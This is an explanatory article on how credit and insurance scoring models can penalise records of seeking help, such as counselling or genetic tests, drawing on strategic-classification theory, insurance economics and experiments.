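# When predictive AI teaches people to hide help-seeking behaviour

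## How a predictor can come to penalise seeking help

In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the US credit card company CompuCredit. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that CompuCredit cut customers' credit limits using an undisclosed scoring model that counted payments to marriage counsellors against them. If seeing a counsellor or having a medical test can lower a person's score, do people who know or suspect this avoid the help, or get it in secret?

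A predictor is a statistical or machine-learned model that turns records about a person into a score, which a lender, insurer, employer or hospital uses in a decision about that person. A help-seeking signal is the trace in those records of a beneficial action, such as a counselling session, a medical test or a request for aid.

### What a predictor learns

Developers build a predictor by taking people whose outcomes they already know, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and fitting a model that maps those people's records to their outcomes as closely as possible. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) explains that credit scoring is based on the assumption that past experience can predict future performance, though not with certainty. The fitted model picks up any record that tends to go with a bad outcome, regardless of why the two go together.

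In debt counselling, for example, non-profit agencies in the United States review a client's budget and debts, and sometimes negotiate lower interest rates with creditors. Roll and Moulton, in *The Impact of Credit Counseling on Consumer Outcomes*, followed 6,094 clients for 18 months and compared them with people who had similar credit scores, debts and payment histories but had not had counselling. Almost two-thirds of the clients had come because their income had fallen. Afterwards, the clients' odds of a charge-off (a debt the lender writes off as uncollectable) were 2.2 times those of the comparison group, and their odds of bankruptcy were 4.0 times as high. Yet their total debt fell by about $11,300 more than the comparison group's, or about $6,600 more after controlling for bankruptcies, charge-offs and foreclosures.

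So someone who had just been to a counsellor was a higher risk than someone with the same credit score who had not, and a lender could predict defaults better with counselling records than without them. Most of the extra risk presumably came from whatever had sent the clients to the agency, although counsellors do sometimes suggest bankruptcy. The effect of the counselling itself is harder to measure, because nobody assigned it at random and a credit file does not show a job lost last week. Selection can also make counselling look more effective than it is. In *The impact of credit counseling on subsequent borrower behavior*, Elliehausen, Lundquist and Staten (2007) studied nearly 8,000 clients and attributed much of their improvement to the kind of person who seeks counselling, though counselling itself was still associated with substantial reductions in debt.

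A signal of risk is a record that tends to accompany a bad outcome. A cause of risk makes the bad outcome more likely, so removing it would help. Counselling can be a signal of default while lowering the chance of it. In an invented example, 200 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers have just lost their jobs. Jobless borrowers default 30% of the time without counselling and 20% with it, and everyone else defaults 4% of the time. A hundred of the jobless borrowers see a counsellor, and nobody else does. The lender can see the payments to counsellors but not the job losses.

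Among the 100 borrowers with a counselling record, 20 default. Among the other 900, 62 default, or about 7%. A model fitted to these data will rate counselled borrowers as nearly three times as risky as the rest, although counselling cut each client's risk by a third. A jobless borrower who skips counselling lowers her predicted risk from 20% to 7% but raises her true risk from 20% to 30%. If the lender could see who had lost a job, the model would favour counselling instead of penalising it, because among jobless borrowers the counselled ones default less. The counselling record is a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for something the predictor cannot see or may not use.

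Marriage counselling shows a similar pattern. The Washington Times (2008) reported a study of 600 Louisiana couples in which those who had counselling during the marriage were substantially more likely to divorce than those who did not. Owen, Rhoades and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment-as-Usual for Couples*, followed 87 military couples before and after they started therapy. Before the first session, satisfaction had been falling and proneness to divorce rising, and both levelled off afterwards. According to the review *Couple therapy in the 2020s*, therapy helps most couples in the short term, but in the few studies that followed couples for four or five years, roughly 35% to 50% had deteriorated or divorced. A record of therapy could therefore predict divorce for years, even if the therapy helped.

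In medicine, even the number of records a patient has can indicate illness. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the files of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics and found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Doctors order more tests for people they are worried about, so a model can detect illness from how often a patient is tested, without using the results.

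### Staying away, hiding and faking

People who expect that getting help will worsen their score can respond with avoidance, going without help for fear of what others will do with the record. They can also respond with concealment, getting help but keeping it out of the record, for example by paying cash or not telling a doctor. In the invented example, suppose that 50 of the 100 clients react in one of these ways.

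| What the 50 do | Default rate with a counselling record | Default rate without one | Defaults among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go openly, as before | 20% | 6.9% | 82 |
| Pay the counsellor in cash | 20% | 7.6% | 82 |
| Stay away | 20% | 8.1% | 87 |

Avoidance produces five extra defaults, which hurt both the borrowers and the lender. Concealment produces none, though the lender now underestimates the risk of the 50 people who paid cash. Outside this example, concealment can also do harm, since a doctor cannot account for a test or treatment that the patient doesn't mention. The lender can hardly tell the two reactions apart, and counselling still looks as dangerous as before.

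Where concealment is easy, it may well be more common than withdrawal. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants saw AI estimates of the privacy risk in online posts that asked for support, and imagined how the people writing them would respond. The most common protective response was to keep seeking support but disclose less, though some participants imagined extreme self-censorship. These responses were imagined for fictional characters, so they are weak evidence of what people would do themselves, but they suggest that withdrawal is only one of the responses to look for.

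Strategic classification is the field of computer science that studies how people change their behaviour in response to a predictor's scoring rule. Much of it concerns gaming, in which people fake a good signal, as a job applicant does by polishing a CV without getting better at the job. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as one that changes both for the better. Avoiding help fits neither description, because it makes the prediction more favourable and the outcome worse.

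A lender can respond to gaming by looking for signals that are harder to fake, but the same approach backfires against concealment. If the lender finds a way to see the cash payments people use to hide their counselling, those people must choose between a bad score and going without a counsellor.

### Six conditions for deterrence

A predictor deters someone from seeking help only when all of the following hold:

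1. The action leaves a record.
2. The record reaches the predictor.
3. The record lowers the score.
4. The person believes that it does.
5. The action is optional.
6. The loss that the person fears outweighs the benefit that the person expects from the help.

Credit analysts traditionally condensed a customer's transactions by hand into a set of chosen features, but newer scoring models can use the transaction records directly. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts default from the amount, date and text description of each transaction. The digital bank Nubank has deployed it to all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Revolut, another digital bank, that was trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records and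 tested on credit scoring, among other tasks. Its inputs include merchant category codes, which classify businesses by trade. With models like these, a payment to a counsellor can affect a credit decision even though nobody at the bank decided to count it.

Some predictors leave out records of seeking help. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit scores, ignores participation in credit counselling of any kind, according to *What's not in my FICO® Scores*, a page on its consumer site, myFICO. But myFICO warns elsewhere that steps a counsellor may advise, such as settling a debt for less than the full amount or closing accounts, might lower the score, so seeking help can still be penalised indirectly.

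The condition most easily overlooked is that people must believe seeking help will count against them. CompuCredit's customers could hardly have avoided marriage counsellors because of a model they had never heard of. In *Privacy, Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Catherine Tucker argues that people who expect a worse outcome if an algorithm uses their data may restrict the data they share or create, which in this case would mean hiding help-seeking or avoiding it. But she also points out that people are poor at foreseeing such uses. Nobody who clicked "like" on curly fries on Facebook could have guessed that researchers would find it predictive of intelligence.

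A false belief about a model can also deter people from seeking help. A borrower may avoid credit counselling, for example, because they wrongly think it lowers their FICO score. In that case the first three conditions fail or do not matter, and the rumour needs correcting.

The last two conditions concern the help itself. Someone with a broken leg goes to hospital even if an insurer may later count the visit against them. Debt counselling is easier to do without. Suppose a borrower expects counselling to save her $1,000, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the record of it will add $5,000 to her borrowing costs. The expected loss is $500, so she goes. If she puts the chance at one in four, the expected loss is $1,250 and she stays away, unless she can hide the visit for less than $1,000 in cost and trouble.

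### Why genetic testing is the main precedent

Researchers have studied these conditions most thoroughly in genetic testing. A genetic test looks for inherited variants that raise the risk of a disease. It is usually optional and often useful. For example, a woman who learns that she carries a variant linked to breast cancer can have earlier screening or preventive surgery. The result goes into her medical file, and insurers have an interest in it.

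Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover an applicant, and at what price. A life insurer asks about age, smoking, illnesses and family history, may order a medical examination, and sets the premium by the applicant's risk class. Health insurers do the same where the law lets them price by health. Elsewhere they have to accept applicants at prices that ignore their medical history. Insurers want test results partly because they fear adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk buy more insurance than the insurer assumed when setting its prices.

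Lawmakers have intervened at different points between the test and the premium. A disclosure duty requires applicants to give insurers any test results they have. A consent law for insurance lets applicants decide whether insurers see their results, while a redisclosure law forbids anyone holding the data from passing it on without the person's agreement. An anti-discrimination law forbids named bodies, such as health insurers or employers, from using certain information even if they have it. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), for example, covers health insurance and employment but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. An informed-consent law for testing requires that people hear about the risks and agree before anyone tests them or keeps their data. It affects what patients believe, possibly by alerting them to a danger they had never considered,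 but does not restrict what insurers do.

In *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Predictive Health Analytics Regulation* (2019), the legal scholar Sharona Hoffman argues that software that predicts a person's future illnesses raises the same worries about discrimination, privacy, accuracy and psychological harm as genetic tests did. Hoffman criticises lawmakers for responding far more weakly to the software than to the tests.

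The comparison with genetic testing is imperfect. As Tucker notes, a genetic result keeps its predictive power for life and also bears on the person's relatives, whereas a payment to a counsellor becomes less predictive over time. The genetic variant is also a cause of the disease, but a counselling session does not cause default. And an insurer that wants a test result has to ask for it explicitly on a form, while a bank's customers get no such warning about what its model uses. Fear of genetic discrimination may therefore well be stronger than fear of an ordinary scoring model, so findings about it need some discounting before they are applied to scoring models.

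### What each kind of evidence can show

No single method covers all six conditions. Researchers can use formal models to work out what people would do if they understood the scoring rule and weighed their options sensibly. This can show that deterrence is possible and where it would be worst, but not that actual patients or borrowers behave that way.

Experiments distinguish cause from coincidence because researchers randomly assign who faces the risk that their data will count against them. The stakes are usually artificial, though, and a volunteer who might lose a few dollars is in a different position from a patient who might lose life insurance.

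Surveys and interviews are the most direct way to learn what people believe, but they are a poor guide to how much those beliefs matter. Someone who says they declined a test because of insurance might have declined it anyway, and someone who hides a test from an insurer may also hide it from an interviewer. Records of test uptake show what people did but not why, and they don't distinguish a test that a patient paid for in cash from one that never took place.

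Changes in the law are the closest thing to an experiment with real consequences. When some US states pass a genetic privacy law and others do not, researchers can compare how genetic testing changes in the two groups. The comparison is misleading if the states that passed the law already differed from the others, and it shows little if few people have heard of the law.

Pilots and doctors are a simpler case because they know a diagnosis can threaten their licence and they have a great deal to lose. But an official usually makes the judgement, so the evidence is more about fear of having a diagnosis on record than about predictors. Evidence from deployed scoring systems can show that a record of counselling or care reached a model and lowered a score, but it seldom includes data on whether customers changed their behaviour.

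## What theory predicts when people anticipate the score

A person who weighs the benefit of help against the expected loss from having it on record will seek help when B is greater than p × L. B is the net benefit of the help, L is the loss the person fears if a predictor uses the record, and p is the person's own estimate of the chance that it will. Suppose counselling is worth $1,500 to a borrower who fears that a record of it would add $3,000 to his borrowing costs. His break-even point is B divided by L, or 0.5. He goes if he puts the chance at 0.1, which makes the expected loss $300, and stays away if he puts it at 0.6, which makes it $1,800.

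The break-even point depends on how much a person needs the help. A borrower who expects to gain only $300 from counselling stays away if the chance of the $3,000 penalty is above 0.1, while one who expects to gain $6,000 goes even if she is certain of the penalty. So the same fear is most likely to deter people with modest problems.

If the borrower can also hide the visit, at a cost of H, he picks the smallest of p × L (going openly), H (going secretly) and B (staying away). Suppose he can hide it by paying cash, at an extra cost of $400. He goes openly if he puts p at 0.1 and pays cash if he puts it at 0.6. He never stays away, because hiding the visit costs him less than losing the help. Under this rule, people give up help only when hiding it is impossible or costs more than the help is worth.

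### How avoidance changes the lender's data

In an invented population of 1,000 borrowers, 100 have severe money problems and default 30% of the time even with counselling. Another 300 have mild problems and default 5% of the time with counselling and 15% without it. The other 600 have no problems, never see a counsellor, and default 4% of the time. At first, everyone with a problem sees a counsellor openly. Then word spreads that counselling hurts a borrower's score, and the borrowers with mild problems, who have less to gain, react.

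| | Everyone with a problem goes openly | Mild group stays away | Mild group pays cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers with a counselling record | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Default rate with a record | 11.25% | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate without a record | 4% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Defaults among all 1,000 | 69 | 99 | 69 |

When the mild group stays away, 30 more people default. Yet the lender's evidence against counselling looks stronger, because the default rate among clients nearly triples and the correlation between having a record and defaulting rises from 0.14 to 0.22. Counselling is no less effective than before, but the clients who did well have left, and those who remain were always the worst risks. The record has become less useful in one respect, since it now identifies only 30 of the 99 defaulters, down from 45 of 69.

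Suppose the lender retrains its model on the new data. Because the first model changed borrowers' behaviour, the gap in predicted risk between those with and without a record grows from about 7 percentage points to about 22. If the penalty grows in proportion, the $3,000 loss becomes roughly $9,200. A borrower who expects to gain $1,500 from counselling now stays away if he puts the chance of the penalty above 0.16, compared with 0.5 before. The borrower who expects to gain $6,000 would have gone before even if the penalty were certain, but she now stays away if she puts the chance above 0.65.

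Routine checks would not reveal the problem, because the retrained model predicts that 30% of borrowers with a record will default, and 30% do. To find the harm, the lender would need to know that the 300 people who avoided counselling would have had 15 defaults with it instead of 45, and no record contains that.

The direction of this feedback depends on which borrowers stop going to counselling. If the severe group stayed away and the mild group kept going, only 5% of borrowers with a record would default. Of the 700 others, 54 (7.7%) would default if counselling had done nothing for the severe group, and more would if it had helped them. A counselling record would then predict a lower default rate, and retraining would remove the penalty. People with severe problems have the most to gain from help, but they may also fear the record more, so we can't tell from theory alone which group would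 stop going first. The feedback also stops if borrowers never learn that the penalty has grown.

Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for cases where deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, argue that institutions should treat the size of the consequences, such as fines or loan terms, as part of the design, because people respond to it. In the borrower's calculation, this is L. A lender that cannot stop its model from using a record could still limit how much a borrower loses because of it. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) shows that some design goals make harmful outcomes inevitable once people adapt. It also shows that replacing maximum accuracy with a criterion that favours precision, the share of flagged people who really belong in the flagged category,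 can eliminate those outcomes.

### Strategic classification and faked signals

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic theory as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first commits to a public rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant can then change his features at a cost known to both players, and does so only if acceptance is worth more than the cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

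Their opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children based on the number of books at home, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, a place is worth $2,000 to a family, and a book costs $10. A family will buy up to 200 books to get in, so the school sets the bar at 300. Only families that started with at least 100 books can reach it without spending more than the place is worth.

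Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule of this sort when the cost function has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. They also argued against keeping the rule secret as the main defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

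This game can represent a borrower's decision to skip counselling, with the $1,500 benefit he gives up as the cost of changing the feature. But it cannot represent how skipping counselling changes his risk of default. Jury judges Contestant by his original features, so in the game a borrower who skips counselling keeps the same chance of default, whereas in the invented population his chance triples.

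### When a rule can encourage real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allowed for responses that are worth encouraging. In their model, a person (the agent) divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and this division is called an effort profile. The evaluator cannot observe the actions, only features such as test scores. Each feature rises with the effort put into certain actions, with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator chooses a rule that turns features into a score, and the agent divides the effort to get the highest score.

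In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. A student can study, which improves both grades, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose a unit of effort adds 3 to the test if spent cheating, 3 to the homework if spent copying, and 2 to each if spent studying. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. But to match one unit of studying on both pieces of work, the student needs two-thirds of a unit of cheating and two-thirds of a unit of copying, or 1.33 units in total. So the teacher can make studying the best choice by giving weight to both. If studying added only 1 to each, the student could match it with two-thirds of a unit in total, and a student who cared only about grades would not study under any grading scheme.

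Their theorem generalises this test. It depends on the least total effort, spent on any mix of actions, that would raise every feature by at least as much as one unit of effort on the action the evaluator wants. If that total is less than one unit, no rule that rewards higher features can induce the action. If it is one unit, a weighted sum of the features can, with suitable weights. The size of the budget affects which weights work, but not whether any do.

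Kleinberg and Raghavan suggested avoidance of public services as a case to formalise with their model. The example comes from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argued that the child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could push families away from food stamps and public housing by counting past use of such services. The model requires features that rise with effort and a rule that rewards higher values, so the service record has to be reversed to "no record of using services". Families can raise that feature with almost no effort by staying away from services, but they cannot raise it by seeking help.

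Whether a scoring rule can encourage a family to seek help depends on what else the evaluator can observe. If using services improves nothing else in the data, the family loses no points by putting its effort elsewhere, and no rule within the model can encourage it to seek help. If using services also improves a recorded feature, such as paying rent on time, and takes less effort than anything else the family could do to improve it, then a rule that rewards on-time rent and gives little or no weight to the service record can encourage the family to seek help. But a lender or agency may have to decide before the benefits of the help show up in any record, while the record of seeking help appears at once.

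Kleinberg and Raghavan's model probably overstates the danger in one respect, because its agents care only about their score. A hungry family has a reason to apply for food stamps whatever the effect on its risk score. The borrower's calculation includes such a reason as B.

### Repeated scoring, uncertainty and real improvement

Two papers examine people whom an institution scores repeatedly. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) shows that the design of the classifier alone can encourage improvement in the long run. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people take a series of increasingly difficult tests with increasing rewards, and a well-designed series can lead them to reach any level honestly, even though gaming is always easier at the time. Both results depend on past actions affecting later outcomes. That could favour seeking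 help, since a borrower who gets his debts under control through counselling will do better in later years. But a permanent record of the counselling would lower his later scores too, so repeated scoring favours seeking help only if the benefits last longer than the penalty.

Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, studied people who are unsure how a classifier works. They found that this uncertainty leads people to put effort into the features they expect to matter more and are surer about, which may not be the ones the institution wants them to improve. A borrower who knows that paying down a credit card raises his score, but has heard conflicting stories about counselling, has a reason to focus on the card. So vague rumours may be enough to steer people away from seeking help.

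Their model also includes features that affect one another, such as diet and cholesterol in predicting heart disease. A doctor may prefer that patients lower their cholesterol through diet instead of medication, even though both reduce the risk. The institution therefore judges which kinds of effort are desirable, and it could judge wrongly, for example by treating medication as a bad sign when the patient needs it.

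*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) models a setting where changing a feature can also change the outcome. It assumes that people who move to a new set of features take on the chance of a good outcome that people with those features had before. In the simplest case, with one feature, an institution should raise its bar by no more than it would if every change were fake, because some of those who cross it have really improved.

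Applying the same assumption to a counselling record gives the wrong answer. In the invented population, borrowers without a record originally defaulted 4% of the time and borrowers with one 11.25%. If the 300 mild cases took on the 4% rate when they dropped counselling, total defaults would fall from 69 to 66, but they rise to 99. Shrivastava and colleagues consider their assumption most suitable where features are real skills or achievements rather than mere signals. The absence of a counselling record is a signal, and the reason it indicates low risk disappears once people start avoiding counselling to keep their records clear.

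### The cost to people who deserve a good score

Models that protect an institution against gaming can be expensive for honest people. When the school raises its bar from 100 books to 300, a family that already owned 150 books has to spend $1,500 on books it doesn't want. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) call this kind of cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define it as the least a person who deserves a positive decision would have to spend to get one, averaged over all such people.

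Milli and colleagues proved that an institution cannot become more accurate against gaming without increasing this burden. Under their assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their features, every classifier is equivalent to one that accepts people whose chance of a good outcome exceeds some threshold. If nobody games the system, the most accurate threshold is 0.5. Once people do, weaker candidates get past that threshold, so the institution can become more accurate only by raising it. A higher threshold never makes acceptance easier for anyone, and it makes acceptance harder for some people who deserve it. They also showed that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, such as those who find it harder to change their features, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

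The proof does not cover people who avoid help. It assumes that people can worsen their prospects without giving anything up and that acceptance in effect depends on those prospects, so nobody can gain by making them worse. A borrower who skips counselling gives up help and worsens his prospects, yet gets a better score. The measure of burden still applies. In the invented population, 355 of the 400 counselled borrowers will repay. If the lender offers its best rate only to people without a counselling record, each of those 355 would have to give up help worth at least $1,500 to get it. Averaged over all 931 borrowers who will repay, the burden is at least $570 each.

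*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) examines whether a strategy-aware classifier can ever benefit the people it scores. It considers features that cause the outcome, and treats incentives as aligned if people also gain when an institution switches from assuming they never adapt to anticipating their responses. A counselling record is a poor candidate for this kind of alignment because the record itself does not cause default.

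### Staying out of the scored decision

Some people may keep getting help and instead decide not to apply for a loan, job or insurance policy. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models this choice for job applicants. A firm screens applicants with a classifier, then gives those who pass a costly but accurate test. Applicants cannot know their own result in advance, but the firm publishes the classifier's precision for each group, which is the share of people passing the screening who prove to be qualified. A person applies if that share is at least as large as the cost of the test as a fraction of the job's value. If the test costs 0.4 of what the job is worth, people in a group with a precision of 0.5 apply and those in a group with a precision of 0.3 do not.

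Horowitz and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the firm can control which groups apply by adjusting the classifier. They proposed a constraint that makes the order in which groups apply depend only on how many of their members are qualified, whichever classifier the firm chooses.

People whose records already exist are among the most likely to withdraw. A patient cannot undo an old diagnosis, so models in which people change their features predict only a lower score for that patient. But the patient can still decide not to apply for life insurance, or avoid further appointments that would add to the file. The same is true of people with a past bankruptcy, or with a record of help they did not choose, such as emergency treatment.

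### Why people might refuse a free test

In the models so far, people stay away because they expect to lose on average. Even people who expect to break even can be deterred if the information would prevent them from insuring against a loss. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, imagined a community whose members can trade claims to next year's crop before knowing the weather. He showed that risk-averse people, who prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, would pay a well-informed outsider not to reveal the weather before they trade. Once everyone knows the weather, people whose claims have become worthless can no longer trade away the risk. Hirshleifer added that the conclusion needs some adjustment when people can use the news to produce more.

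Bardey and De Donder (2015), in *Genetic Testing with Primary Prevention and Moral Hazard*, applied this reasoning to health insurance when people must disclose every test result to insurers. In their model, the test is free and perfectly accurate, and it shows whether a person has a genetic predisposition to a disease. A precaution, such as surgery or a change of diet, reduces the risk only for people with the predisposition.

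If each unit of money in their numerical example is $10,000, everyone earns $50,000 and the disease costs $30,000. Thirty per cent of people have a 60% chance of the disease and the rest have a 10% chance. Insurers compete until they make no profit, so an untested person pays the average cost of $7,500. Someone who takes the test will pay either $18,000 or $3,000. The average is still $7,500, but the test replaces a known premium with a gamble. With the preferences in the example, a person would pay about $300 to avoid that gamble, so if no useful precaution is available, nobody takes the test even when it is free.

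The precaution gives people a reason to get tested. The table shows the model's predictions if the precaution lowers a predisposed person's risk from 60% to 50%. It expresses the burden of the precaution as an equivalent loss of income for an untested person.

| Burden of the precaution | Untested people take it? | People take the test? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $260 | Yes | No | Sparing low-risk people so small a burden does not make up for the gamble |
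| $260 to $890 | Yes | Yes | Most people learn that they can safely skip the precaution |
| $890 to $2,300 | No | Yes | Those with a bad result learn that the precaution is worth taking |
| $2,300 to $3,300 | No | No | The precaution would still help after a bad result, but too little to make up for the gamble |
| Over $3,300 | No | No | No result would change what anyone does |

People therefore take the test only when the precaution is neither too easy nor too hard. This range of difficulty widens as the precaution becomes more effective. In the example, a precaution that lowers the risk by less than about 4 percentage points never makes the test worthwhile, while one that removes the inherited risk entirely does so even if it is very easy. So the model predicts that insurers' use of results will deter people mainly from tests that would not change what they do. The health damage should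 be smaller than the fall in testing suggests, although some people in the fourth row would have taken a precaution if they had known their result.

Insurers often cannot observe a precaution such as exercise. When they can't, insurers in Bardey and De Donder's model leave customers to bear part of the cost of illness, to give them a reason to look after themselves. Untested people get less cover than those with a bad result, because the precaution is less likely to work for them and they need a stronger incentive to take it. When the precaution takes little effort, this lower cover makes remaining untested less attractive, and some people take the test who otherwise would not. The middle range remains, with somewhat different limits.

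The 2015 model leaves no room for concealment. In *A Welfare Analysis of Genetic Testing in Health Insurance Markets* (2024), Bardey and De Donder doubt that anyone could enforce a duty to disclose, since people can post a sample abroad and read the results online, so they model a consent law. Under this law, people with good results reveal them and people with bad results pretend to be untested. In their numerical example, more testing makes people worse off on average as long as insurers charge the untested and the pretenders the same price, because the growing number of pretenders pushes that price up. Welfare drops further when insurers start to offer separate contracts, and more testing improves it only after that. A Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract for a talk by the economist Richard Peter ranks four kinds of insurance rule, with a duty to disclose first and a ban on insurers' use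 of the information last. Both conclusions assume that what customers reveal depends on law or choice. A bank that reads its customers' transactions is closer to the 2015 model's enforceable disclosure duty, because it doesn't rely on customers to report anything.

### How realistic the assumptions are

All of these models assume that people have some idea of the rule, but they differ in how much. Hardt and colleagues assume that Contestant knows it exactly. Applicants in the model by Horowitz and colleagues know only a published average for their group, and those studied by Efthymiou and colleagues have a rough and possibly mistaken belief. The borrower needs only a belief about one record, so deterrence can occur with far less knowledge than gaming requires. He only has to suspect that counselling will lower his credit score to avoid a counsellor, whereas to game the score he would have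 to know which changes will raise it.

Few people calculate as precisely as the models require. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that individuals are unlikely to choose exactly the best response, and Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioural biases to future work. Insurance requires the most calculation, because a patient would have to forecast the premium after each possible result and weigh that risk against the value of a precaution. In Bardey and De Donder's model, people are identical before the test, so either all of them take it or none do. If patients differ in their fears and in how much they would gain, the share who take the test should change gradually instead of jumping between none and all at the limits in the table.

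The prediction that some people will avoid help is more robust than these details. It requires only that people who fear the record more, or need the help less, are less likely to go. The size of the effect depends on how many people are close to their break-even point. No model gives that number, and neither do the experiments in these papers. Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on real reviews from a Brazilian social network, but modelled the spammers' responses. Horowitz and colleagues combined real data with simulated applicants, and Efthymiou and colleagues ran numerical experiments based on a medical study of heart disease. Measuring how many people stay away requires observing how real people respond to a rule that may use their data against them.

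## Laboratory and field experiments on data that may be used against people

Experimenters can count how many people are deterred by the threat that a record will be used against them, at least in an artificial decision, because the experimenters set the benefit and the possible loss and observe what people choose.

### A test that the insurer will see

Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla (2019), in *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected by …*, compared a duty to disclose genetic test results to insurers with a consent law, which lets people keep a bad result to themselves. Their model predicts that more people take the test under a consent law, and that fewer take it under either rule as its price rises. It also predicts that people prefer the consent law when the test is cheap and the disclosure duty when it is expensive, because untested customers pay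 less for insurance if nobody can hide a bad result.

Bardey and colleagues tested this on 67 master's students in economics at Toulouse, whose average age was 22. Each student began with €36 and a sealed envelope. Half the envelopes held a green card, which stood for a low risk of disease, and half held a red card, for a high risk. The students knew these odds but read nothing about genes, illness or insurers. In each of 20 tasks, they saw how much opening the envelope or leaving it sealed would cost them with either colour of card, then chose between the two. Each student was paid for one randomly chosen task. Sessions lasted under an hour, and the average payment was €23.

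The amounts came from the model. The disease costs €25.20, and fully insured customers pay a premium equal to their average cost, which is €14 for a high-risk person, €2.80 for a low-risk person and €8.40 for someone untested. Everyone also pays €3.60 for a precaution, except people who learned from the test that they don't need it. The test costs €2, €4, €6 or €8. Under the consent law, the premium for "untested" customers rises with the share of them who are hiding a bad result. The table shows what a student would have left if the test cost €2.

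| | Without the test | After a bad result | After a good result | Average with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | €24.00 | €16.40 | €31.20 | €23.80 |
| Consent law, if half of the "untested" are hiding a bad result | €21.20 | €19.20 | €31.20 | €25.20 |

Under the consent law, nearly everyone took the €2 test. Under the disclosure duty, only five of the 67 students (7.5%) did, and nobody took the test at €6 or €8. Bardey and colleagues estimated that, under the consent law, a student's chance of taking the test fell by 17 percentage points when the price rose from €2 to €4, by another 40 points at €6 and another 31 at €8. So the students behaved much as the model predicts.

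Bardey and colleagues conclude that the students were extremely sensitive to the risk of discrimination, but that is hard to infer from these payoffs. Under the disclosure duty, taking even the cheapest test lowered a student's average payoff by 20 cents, so a student who was indifferent to risk would also have refused it. The test's only medical benefit, letting a low-risk person skip the €3.60 precaution, was worth €1.80 on average. To measure the fear of discrimination, the researchers would have needed a test that cost less than €1.80, so that students who refused it gave up money on average to avoid the gamble.

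Under the consent law, the students had a strong financial reason to take the test. In the table, the test raises the average payoff by €4.00, which combines a €4.20 gain from lower premiums with a €0.20 loss on the medical side. A student with a green card could prove it and avoid the high premium that insurers charged people who might be hiding something. The more of those people there were, the more students took the test. A consent law can therefore increase testing partly because people with no result to show pay higher premiums.

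The consent law led to more testing, but when the test cost €6 or €8, most students preferred the disclosure duty, which let them leave the envelope sealed and pay the ordinary premium. Bardey and colleagues point out that a government trying to encourage genetic testing might therefore choose a law that most voters don't want. They knew of only one earlier experiment on how people acquire and disclose health data, by Schudy and Utikal, and it did not examine the choice between these two rules.

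### When the odds are vague

Unlike the students in Toulouse, who knew exactly what would happen after a bad result, someone who wonders whether a bank will notice a payment to a counsellor is uncertain about the consequences. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of uncertainty in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, with 610 online workers on a simulated shopping site.

Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give three pieces of personal data to an AI system and get a personalised basket worth 35 coins. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge the participant 30 coins more on a later purchase. In terms of the borrower's calculation, the benefit B was 15 coins and the loss L was 30, so the break-even chance of a leak was 0.5.

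Half the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Some participants risked a leak of their gender, age and income range, and others a leak of their attitudes to risk, waiting and sharing money. A comparison group provided the same demographic data with no risk of a leak, but a lottery with the same odds decided whether they paid a surcharge of 30 coins. Their choices show how people treat the gamble when privacy is not at stake. The table gives the share who chose the personalised basket.

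| What could cost them 30 coins | Chance known to be 30% | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of their preferences | About 50% | 42% |
| A leak of their gender, age and income | About 50% | 34% |

When the odds were known, the threat of a leak made no measurable difference. The gamble itself still put people off, since about half of each group turned down a basket worth 6 coins more on average. When the odds were vague, people who risked a leak were clearly less willing to accept than people who risked a surcharge.

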